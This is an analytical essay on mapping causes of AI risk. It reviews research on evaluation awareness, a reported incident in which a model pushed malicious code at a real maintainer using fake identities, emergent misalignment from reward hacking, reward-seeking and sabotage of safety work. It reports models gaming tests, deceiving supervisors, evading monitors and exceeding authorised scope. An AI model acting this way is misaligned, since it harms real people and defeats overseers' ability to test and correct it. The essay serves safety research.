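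The author prefers this to starting from a known risk and working backwards, because people who already fear a risk tend to look for reasons to fear it. That is a fair criticism of most existing maps. The author estimates that the post took 30 to 60 minutes to write, and concedes that the analysis might prove intractable.

Whether it does depends mainly on the length of the list. Each capability is either in a combination or out of it, so n capabilities form 2ⁿ combinations, including the empty one:

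- 15 capabilities form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations.
- 50 capabilities form 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 quadrillion combinations.

A person spending one minute on each of the 32,768 combinations could get through them in about 14 working weeks, and AI systems could do it much faster. The combinations from the longer list would take around 36 million years, even at one second each. Allowing three levels of each ability instead of two would raise even the shorter list to more than 14 million combinations. These estimates cover only the time spent thinking about each combination. Building and testing a model with exactly those abilities would be far more expensive and often impossible.

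If extra capabilities never make a system less able to do harm, analysts don't have to judge every combination of capabilities separately. Suppose they decide that two particular capabilities out of 15 are enough for some risk. Every combination that contains both must then be enough too, which settles 8,192 combinations, a quarter of the total. This shortcut works for what a system *can* do but not for what it *will* do, since a better understanding of its situation might make a well-meaning model more careful.

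Checking pairs takes much less work. A list of n capabilities has n(n − 1) possible arrows from one capability to another, because each could affect any of the others. That makes 210 arrows for a list of 15 and 2,450 for a list of 50. A small group of experts could go through 210 arrows in a few days and write down the evidence for each.

But an arrow between two capabilities means that one strengthens the other, which is a different matter from the question in the LessWrong post. Two abilities might be dangerous together even if neither strengthens the other. For example, a model could use one to find a security flaw and the other to persuade someone to leave it open. To show this, a map needs a separate node for the harm, with an arrow from each ability and a rule for combining their effects.

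Maps built from pairs also miss effects that need three or more factors at once. For example, keeping up a deception for several weeks might take situational awareness, planning and persuasion, so that models with all three succeed 30% of the time and models with only two never do. A team that tested every pair in models lacking the third ability would find no effect. Each ability has an arrow to the outcome by the definition in the previous section, but the arrow appears only when the other two abilities are present. On a map with 15 nodes, each arrow has 13 other nodes in the background, which can take 8,192 different settings if each node is either present or absent. Checking all 210 arrows is a small job only if most of those settings make no difference.

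Pairwise tests also fail to distinguish direct from indirect effects. If planning improves persuasion and persuasion improves deception, a test of planning and deception alone will find an effect. The map-maker may then draw an arrow straight from planning to deception, although planning affects deception only through persuasion. A reader of the map would expect planning to improve deception even in a model that cannot persuade anyone.

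If the list of capabilities is short, a reasonable compromise is for analysts to think about every triple and for experimenters to test only the handful that existing maps highlight. Fifteen capabilities form 455 triples, which is few enough for this approach. Fifty capabilities form 19,600, so someone has to choose between them on other grounds.

### Where the maps disagree

| Map | Outcome | Power-seeking | Situational awareness | Basis |
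|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues | Power-seeking that could end human control | Result of broad, misaligned goals | One node, a matter of degree | Argument and published experiments |
| Carlsmith | Permanent loss of human power | Result of planning for flawed objectives | "Strategic awareness" instead | Argument and personal probabilities |
| Chen and colleagues | Deception | Incentive, so a cause | One of four kinds of perception, drawing on the other three | Literature survey and analogy with fraud |
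| Bengio and colleagues | Loss of control | Not in the capability list | One capability, separate from theory of mind | Expert review of the literature |
| AIRE, as listed by Azarm and colleagues | Loss of control | Propensity, so a cause | One capability | List without arrows between items |
| Apollo Research | Loss of control through AI research | Not a starting condition | Not a starting condition | Published scenarios and own expertise |

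The lists of necessary abilities differ less than they seem to. Four of AIRE's five capabilities also appear among the seven of Bengio and colleagues. The fifth, the ability to do AI research, is central to Apollo's map. Bengio and colleagues also list theory of mind, persuasion and oversight evasion, which AIRE leaves out. Some of the remaining differences arise because the maps have different outcomes. For example, a system can deceive one user without being able to copy itself to another computer.

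Researchers still disagree about whether anything is strictly necessary for loss of control. Uuk and colleagues say that autonomy is, while Bengio and colleagues report no consensus on the required combination. Persuasion shows why strong claims of necessity are risky. Ngo and colleagues sketch one future in which AI assistants manipulate their users and gradually take over important decisions, and another in which AI systems develop new weapons. The first depends on persuasion, but in the second hacking could replace it. An accurate map would join such routes with an OR, and very few abilities would be needed for all of them. Carlsmith's wording allows for this because it requires superhuman performance on *some* tasks that bring power, without specifying which.

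Misalignment isn't strictly necessary either. Apollo's map and Carlsmith's argument both require it, but Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of restrictions. A perfectly obedient system might comply, so better alignment with its user would make this route more dangerous.

The maps differ on whether power-seeking is a cause or an effect. Carlsmith, like Ngo and colleagues, treats it as a result of a model's goals and planning. Chen and colleagues list it among the incentives for deception, and Huang and colleagues classify it as a motive, alongside self-preservation and sycophancy. Part of this difference is easy to reconcile, because broad goals could lead to power-seeking, which could then lead to deception.

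The remaining disagreement is over whether power-seeking is a means to other ends or a goal in its own right. If it is a means, it should disappear when extra power would not help with the task, but if training has made it a goal, as Ngo and colleagues and Carlsmith both allow, it should persist. Experimenters could check by giving a model the same task twice, once where additional access is useful and once where it is plainly useless. Developers would correct the underlying goal if power-seeking is a means, and the desire for power itself if it is a goal.

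Two propensities can also be linked by definition. Carlsmith counts lying about one's goals as an example of power-seeking, and Azarm and colleagues include concealment as one of its five dimensions. On either definition, a finding that power-seeking models deceive more would partly reflect how power-seeking was scored. Uuk and colleagues similarly treat self-preservation as a special case of power-seeking, so a map with both nodes should not have a causal arrow between them unless one is redefined.

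Situational awareness is the node that most needs splitting. Ngo and colleagues treat it as a single ability that comes in degrees, but include in it knowledge of how supervisors will react, knowledge of being a machine-learning system, and knowledge of how the system interacts with the world. Chen and colleagues would put much of the first under theory of mind and much of the second under self-knowledge. Carlsmith's strategic awareness is different again, because a system could understand the value of money and computing power without knowing whether it was being tested.

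The maps also differ on what situational awareness leads to. Huang and colleagues place it under monitoring evasion, which suggests that it matters because it helps a system hide. Uuk and colleagues connect it more widely, including to autonomy, self-replication and a more deliberate kind of reward hacking. If they are right, better monitoring would address only some of the danger.

Splitting the node would make these claims easier to test. Useful parts might be self-knowledge, recognition of tests, and prediction of how overseers will respond. For example, a researcher can tell a model which company made it without making it any better at spotting a test. If the model then deceives no more than before, the result counts against an arrow from self-knowledge to deception but provides very little evidence about arrows from the other two parts.

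## Does situational awareness make models more deceptive or only harder to test?

Situational awareness may enable deception, and it may also change test results. Researchers have studied both links more closely than most others on the maps, and the evidence is much better for the effect on test results.

Almost all the experiments measure how models behave in tests, so they mainly address whether situational awareness makes models harder to test. The case that awareness enables deception in ordinary use therefore depends on argument and on demonstrations of what models can do.

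### How aware current models are

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) tested leading models for the abilities that scheming would require. They wrote five tests of stealth (the ability to reason about oversight and get around it) and eleven of situational awareness. They argue that a model that fails these tests almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested in 2025 showed a concerning level of either ability.

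This argument treats stealth and awareness as necessary for scheming, so it is reassuring only while models keep failing tests of these abilities. By 2026, it was less clear that they were still failing. In April, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that its new model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring, so these results show a capability but provide little evidence about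 propensity.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured evaluation awareness directly. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats.

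A model may recognise a test when asked about it but not consider the possibility unprompted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through simulated cybersecurity challenges that were really tests of its conduct. In its written reasoning, the model raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

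Counting written comments about being tested also misses suspicions that a model doesn't write down. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of published findings, reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. Written counts can also exaggerate differences between models. According to the same summary, Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than its predecessor, but Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

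Still, most of the 2026 measurements show evaluation awareness rising. Anthropic reported in June that its Sonnet 5 model voiced suspicions that it was being tested, and did so significantly more than earlier models, while also improving on most alignment measures. GPT-6 Astra voiced much more evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the news outlet Transformer pointed out that the true increase may be larger because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research tested Astra before release and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator had already declined to give an alignment verdict on another model for the same reason.

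Models also sometimes suspect that real tasks are tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal traffic. Even at this low rate, a company running a million real tasks would see thousands in which the model doubted that the stakes were real.

### What happens when researchers change a model's awareness

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. On tests unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%, according to dig.watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. But the trained models were often more aware of being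 evaluated, so some of the improvement might exist only in tests.

The study also gave causal evidence that awareness of being tested lowered covert behaviour and unawareness raised it. Training therefore affected covert action through at least two routes, better principles and test recognition. The fall of 12.6 percentage points in o3's covert action combines both effects.

A rough calculation limits how much of the fall awareness alone could explain. Suppose that training changed nothing except test recognition, that o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and that it still acted covertly 13% of the time otherwise. To bring the overall rate down to 0.4%, it would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests:

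0.13 × (1 − 0.97) ≈ 0.004

The required share is even higher if the original model already recognised some tests, because its rate in the tests it didn't recognise would then have been above 13%. So unless the trained model recognised nearly every test, better principles or some other effect of training must have caused part of the reduction. Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test can't settle this, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

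Other researchers change the model's internal activity. In *activation steering*, they find a pattern of activity that distinguishes, for example, test prompts from real ones, then add or subtract it while the model runs. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues on a *model organism*, a model built to have a property researchers want to study. Steering this model towards "deployment" made it behave more as it would in real use, even though the prompt still contained a sign that it was being tested.

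A steering result is stronger evidence than a correlation, but steering can also be an unclean intervention, because the pattern may represent more than one concept. Steering with patterns for many unrelated properties can change how often jailbreaks succeed, because those patterns overlap with the one for refusing requests. If steering makes a model both less suspicious and worse behaved, the worse behaviour could therefore come from weaker refusal rather than reduced suspicion.

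Simple sentences in the prompt can work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a particular marker when it classifies its situation as an evaluation. Telling the model that it was being evaluated made the marker more frequent on every dataset, and telling it that it was not being evaluated made the marker almost disappear. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because companies can also evaluate deployed models. An experiment that used only the deployment sentence would therefore have underestimated the link between evaluation awareness and the marker.

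The size of this effect doesn't generalise to ordinary models, because nobody chose the causes of their behaviour in tests. But the experiment shows that a model can act on its awareness without mentioning it, and that small differences in wording change how much an intervention changes the node.

### The July 2026 incident

The strongest evidence against a simple link between awareness and misbehaviour comes from an accident during a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026. The institute ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, asking each to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment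 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in nine of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution, which may have pushed the model towards forbidden ones. But in other runs it acted this way even though it had all the instructions it needed.

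Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The obvious explanation is that it attacked them only because it thought they were simulated. If so, the map should include an arrow from "believes the target is simulated" to "attacks", and convincing the model that the target is real should prevent the attack.

### The replay

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. When a long task fills a model's working memory, the model continues from a written summary of the task so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed its misleading language about "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Others stated or implied that the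 maintainer was outside the authorised scope or that the attack would not help to solve the challenge. The researchers then either let the model carry on or asked it about its situation. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still continued the attack, or prepared a further one, in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be as low as about 89%, but any effect of the clarifications on its behavior was small at best.

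An explicit order had a much larger effect than the long list of facts about the victim, which had made no visible difference. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs, a drop of 88 percentage points. Those three attacks are still alarming because each one directly disobeyed the summary.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the model misbehaved only because it thought it was in a test. The intervention greatly changed the model's stated belief but barely changed its behaviour. The claim could still hold if the belief that guides a model while it works differs from its answer to a direct question. This has some support, since Mythos 5 kept writing during many of the attacks that its targets were simulated. But in that case, evidence had little effect on the belief that guided its work, so giving the model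 more accurate information would not be a reliable safeguard.

The arrow may partly run the other way, from attacking to believing that the target is simulated. As its attack went on, Mythos 5 more often said that the maintainer was simulated, though it had little reason to. In 18 of those 25 runs, another model judged that the new information pointed against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the information pointed towards a connection in one run and neither way in six. Mythos 5 also argued poorly for its conclusion. It treated the maintainer's use of an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, and sometimes cited dates in 2026 as proof of a fake environment, although 2026 was the correct year. All the bad arguments that the researchers catalogued supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

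Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. On a causal map, a drive to complete the task would then be a confounder, because it would cause both the attack and the belief used to excuse it. The researchers had no access to details of the training, so their evidence for this cause is indirect.

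Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The result depends somewhat on the question asked. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether anyone would be harmed, the contradiction between the models' answers and their actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

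### Memorised tests, role-play and general capability

A model may recognise a test because it saw the questions during training, in which case a high score reflects memory more than insight into its situation. This is a problem for measurements that use public benchmarks. Models may also respond to the typical layout of test questions, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that measurements of internal activity can pick up this formatting rather than awareness. Memory is a weaker explanation for the behaviour in the replay, which came from an unpublished transcript, or for results on the 100 new scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues generated to see how common such attacks were. Memory could still matter for later models if their developers trained them on similar cases. OpenAI revised its system card for Astra to identify which alignment tests it had built after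 training, which readers need to know to judge whether memory could explain the results.

Role-play is harder to rule out. A model might behave badly because a scenario reads like a story that calls for a villain, or because it infers that the researchers want to see misbehaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers some support for the second idea. Training models to be more sycophantic made them appear better at detecting signs of a test. Steering OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b with internal features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. High evaluation awareness is therefore poor evidence of a hidden agenda, because a sycophantic model may have it too.

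For Mythos 5, the replay counts against the simplest role-play account, since the model had read repeatedly that the victim was real. But the replay was itself a simulation, and the model could have sensed that. In only 9% of runs, its reasoning considered whether its tool results were simulated, so stated suspicion can't explain most of the attacks, though unstated suspicion remains possible. The original incident is useful evidence here because Mythos 5 attacked targets that were real. Models can also sincerely mistake a real environment for a simulation. In other incidents Anthropic has described, Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

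General capability is the most likely confounder in comparisons between models. Larger models in the same family tend to recognise tests better, and stronger models are also better at carrying out attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas the other models mostly reasoned that attacking was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in the new scenarios, but this may reflect a lack of ability more than a low propensity to attack.

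Capability doesn't explain all the differences between models. In April 2026, UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotaging safety research once the sabotage had begun. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, but Opus 4.7, a successor to Opus 4.6, never did. Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than weaker Anthropic models, although better reasoning should produce fewer. The anti-scheming study and the replay mostly avoid this problem because they compare each model with itself, so they deserve more weight than comparisons between models.

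### Two kinds of awareness with different effects

In the 100 new scenarios, each model faced a simulated cybersecurity challenge after several failed attempts and could reach an unauthorised target. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to that target, and the share in which it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Developer | Attempted an attack | Called its tool results fabricated |
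|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | under 10% |

Among the three OpenAI models, those that more often thought their surroundings were fake also attacked more. Perhaps they thought the attack was harmless, although it was outside their instructions either way. Among the Anthropic models, the newer ones suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did, and they attacked much less. Believing that the surroundings are fake and believing that one's conduct is being tested are both forms of evaluation awareness, but the first may encourage misbehaviour and the second may discourage it. A causal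 map that combined them in one node would show a weak or confusing effect on misbehaviour.

These patterns come from eight models that differ in many ways, so they suggest the two arrows without establishing them. The Anthropic pattern is also disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. By the same calculation used for o3, if Mythos 5.1 would still attack in 60% of the runs where it suspected nothing, and never where it suspected a test, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to reach a rate of 0.3%. Such a high rate of suspicion is possible but hard to reach, so awareness alone is a less likely explanation than a mixture of awareness and improved training.

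The test setting can even change which of two models behaves worse. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, however, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. The published rates fit two explanations. Astra may have recognised OpenAI's test as a check on its conduct and treated the other scenarios as harmless simulations, or its training may have fixed the specific behaviour that OpenAI was testing for.

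A factorial experiment could separate the two kinds of awareness. For each run of the same model, researchers would randomly choose whether to tell it that its targets are real or simulated, and independently choose whether to tell it that someone is or is not reviewing its conduct. The replay varied only what the model knew about its target. If a model turns out to restrain itself because it believes someone is watching, it will behave better in tests than in unsupervised work, and the gap will grow as it gets better at telling the two apart.

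## Can training in one bad tendency produce others?

Training a model in one bad tendency can produce others, at least sometimes. After researchers trained models to cheat on programming tasks, some also disrupted monitoring or framed a colleague, which nobody had trained them to do. But similar training leaves other models almost unchanged outside programming, and a single line in the training prompt can prevent most of the spread to other bad behavior.

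The best evidence comes from training one copy of a model in a bad tendency and a matched copy in something harmless, then comparing the two. If researchers compare the first copy only with the original model, any difference might come from the extra training itself rather than from the bad tendency.

### The first experiments

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded dishonesty, which progressed from agreeing with the user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model a chance to edit the code that calculated its own reward, which it had not encountered in training. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never edited its reward code in 100,000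 trials.

The training probably made tampering at least thirty times more frequent, though it remained rare and the last training tasks already resembled the test. When the researchers later trained the model not to game the early tasks, it tampered less but did not stop. A tendency can therefore outlast the one that produced it, so removing the first tendency on a causal map may not be enough once later ones have formed.

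In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a much broader effect of the same name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. Neither the original GPT-4o nor a copy fine-tuned on secure code gave any misaligned answers to them.

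The most informative comparison was with a third copy, trained on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it in every example, for instance to teach a class on computer security. This copy showed practically no broad misalignment, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the problem. The difference was what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

### Cheating with and without permission

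Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate deliberately bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether the same effect could arise by accident. RL, or reinforcement learning, is training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

The researchers first taught a model about three ways of cheating on programming tests, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents. One trick was to end the program early and report success before the tests could run. They then trained the model on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models and that were open to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to score worse on all the misalignment tests. When asked to work on code for AI safety research,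 it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Comparison models that did not learn to cheat showed no rise in misalignment.

The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable, a technique they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its final misalignment was 75% to 90% lower.

The two models did nearly the same things and earned nearly the same rewards, but one had learned to cheat against its developers' wishes and the other had learned to cheat with their permission. Only the first lesson carries over much to other ways of defying developers. A map with a plain arrow from "reward hacking" to "sabotage" would therefore overpredict sabotage by the inoculated model. The map needs a second cause, "the model takes the hacking to be forbidden", and a rule that combines the two causes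 roughly as an AND.

The rule is only rough, because some misalignment remained. In *Conditional Misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also warn that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A model may pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

### How well the result holds up

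Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at UK AISI tried to reproduce the result with open ones. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained four models from two families, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on programming problems where the same three tricks were possible. Their comparison models had identical reinforcement learning on problems where the tricks were disabled. These are a better comparison than the original models without this training, because they differ from the cheating models only in the opportunity to cheat.

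In one version of the experiment, the models' only source of information about the tricks was invented documents. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows the results for the models that learned to cheat. Each was trained twice, and the two runs differed only by chance.

| Training run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Average over all misalignment tests |
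|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Each average covers six tests, so the first run's 65% for framing a colleague accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points in its average. Someone who read only the average might draw an arrow on the map from reward hacking to misalignment in general, when most of the effect is on one behaviour. The two Olmo 7B runs also differ by 26 points on that test through chance alone.

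The increase over the comparison model was clear for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, because the 7B comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misalignment, without any cheating. In another version, which combined the documents with descriptions of the tricks in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat but its misalignment score fell.

Models can also learn to cheat without becoming more broadly misaligned. In a separate experiment, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on a wider range of coding tasks and let them discover ways to cheat on their own. Both learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote that it was going to cheat, but their scores on the misalignment tests from Anthropic's study stayed near zero. The scores stayed there even when prompts condemned cheating in the strongest terms, which should have raised them if forbidden cheating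 were enough to cause broader misalignment.

One possible reason is that documents about reward hacking teach a model to think of the tricks as a single bad habit, while a model that discovers them on its own may learn only a set of useful techniques. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this is right, but they are evidence against assuming that the link holds for language models in general.

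### Learning to please the grader

A model might learn from cheating to work out what its grader wants and do that, rather than learning a trick or malice. This is *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to distinguish it from reward hacking. In a boat-racing game, an AI learned to spin in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking, but the AI had no concept of a grader and so could not seek its approval. A model that could fake its test results, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking.

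Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. Their measure is the difference between the copies:

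grader gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, leadership wants f)

R is the rate at which the model does f. The second authority is there because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that everyone else shared it. In early trials with a single authority, models made that assumption, and the measure did not show whom they had been trained to please.

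The researchers applied this to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They began with matters of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set any two of those other authorities against each other, the model's preference for one over the other changed little. If later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents, those preferences should have grown stronger too.

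They then tested the model's honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it thought would earn a reward. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership treats broken promises as failures, but reasoned that the grader would fail it for not finishing. It then wrote that it would deceive the supervisor.

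The table contains evidence for two arrows. The first runs from "believes the grader rewards finishing" to "breaks promises". The evidence for it is strong because the researchers set the belief themselves in otherwise identical copies. The second runs from reinforcement learning to reward-seeking. The evidence for it comes from a single run of a single model, with no copy that spent the same time on another kind of training. OpenAI had also found that the model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, so growing awareness of being graded may be part of the same change.

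vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This could mean that Olmo's training does not produce reward-seeking, or that the documents did not take hold. Højmark and colleagues had warned about that ambiguity, since they needed many attempts to get the documents to work reliably.

They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one matter of style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Reward hacking and reward-seeking therefore appear to go together. But they compared the trained models with the original ones, so the rise might come from reinforcement learning on coding in general. A comparison model like UK AISI's, with the same training but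 no chance to cheat, would help to show whether it does.

### Why a trait spreads during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for questions like these. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work on many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

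A simpler equation, from population genetics, shows why this could happen. Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts show some trait, and that attempts with the trait earn an average reward of r₁ and those without it earn r₀. One step of training then changes p by about

Δp ≈ k · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀)

where k stands for the speed of learning. If the trait never appears, p is zero and training cannot reinforce it. This is why it mattered that Anthropic and UK AISI first told their models about the tricks. Rarity is less protection than it seems, however. With a constant advantage in reward, a trait that starts in one attempt in 10,000 needs only twice as long to reach half of all attempts as a trait that starts in one in 100.

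The difference r₁ − r₀ includes all the extra reward that accompanies a trait, whether or not the trait caused it. If a model thinks about its overseers mostly when it is about to exploit a faulty test, rewarding the exploit will make such thoughts more common, even if they did nothing to help it succeed. Biologists call this hitchhiking, after genes that spread because they sit next to useful ones. On a causal map, the reward is then a confounder, and removing one trait would not affect the other.

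Training on more varied tasks can favor a general habit over tricks that each work in only one task. Suppose a trick starts in 1 of 100 attempts, while the habit of asking what the grader wants, which works in every task, starts in 1 of a million. Suppose also that each rewarded step multiplies a trait's odds by about 1.01. If all the training is on one task, the trick reaches half of all attempts after about 460 steps. It soon earns nearly all the available reward, so the habit no longer has an advantage and remains rare. If the training is spread over 100 tasks, each with its own trick, the habit gains from every step and reaches half of all attempts after about 1,380 steps. By then each trick has had only about 14 steps and is still close to 1%.

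The numbers are invented, but *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a mathematical toy model, also concluded that enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it was at the start. This is awkward for developers, because variety is also a standard remedy for models that learn a narrow trick instead of the task.

There is some evidence that calculations of this kind work on real models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a behaviour's initial frequency and its advantage under the reward together predicted how it changed during reinforcement learning better than initial frequency alone. A related equation, with its one constant fitted on a single run, predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Predicting reward is easier than predicting deception, though, because developers measure reward at every step and may never have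 measured how often a model deceives.

### A penalty that hid the cheating

Training can also weaken a link. Google did this by accident when a penalty for reward hacking reached a model's written reasoning, in a small run that was not part of any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

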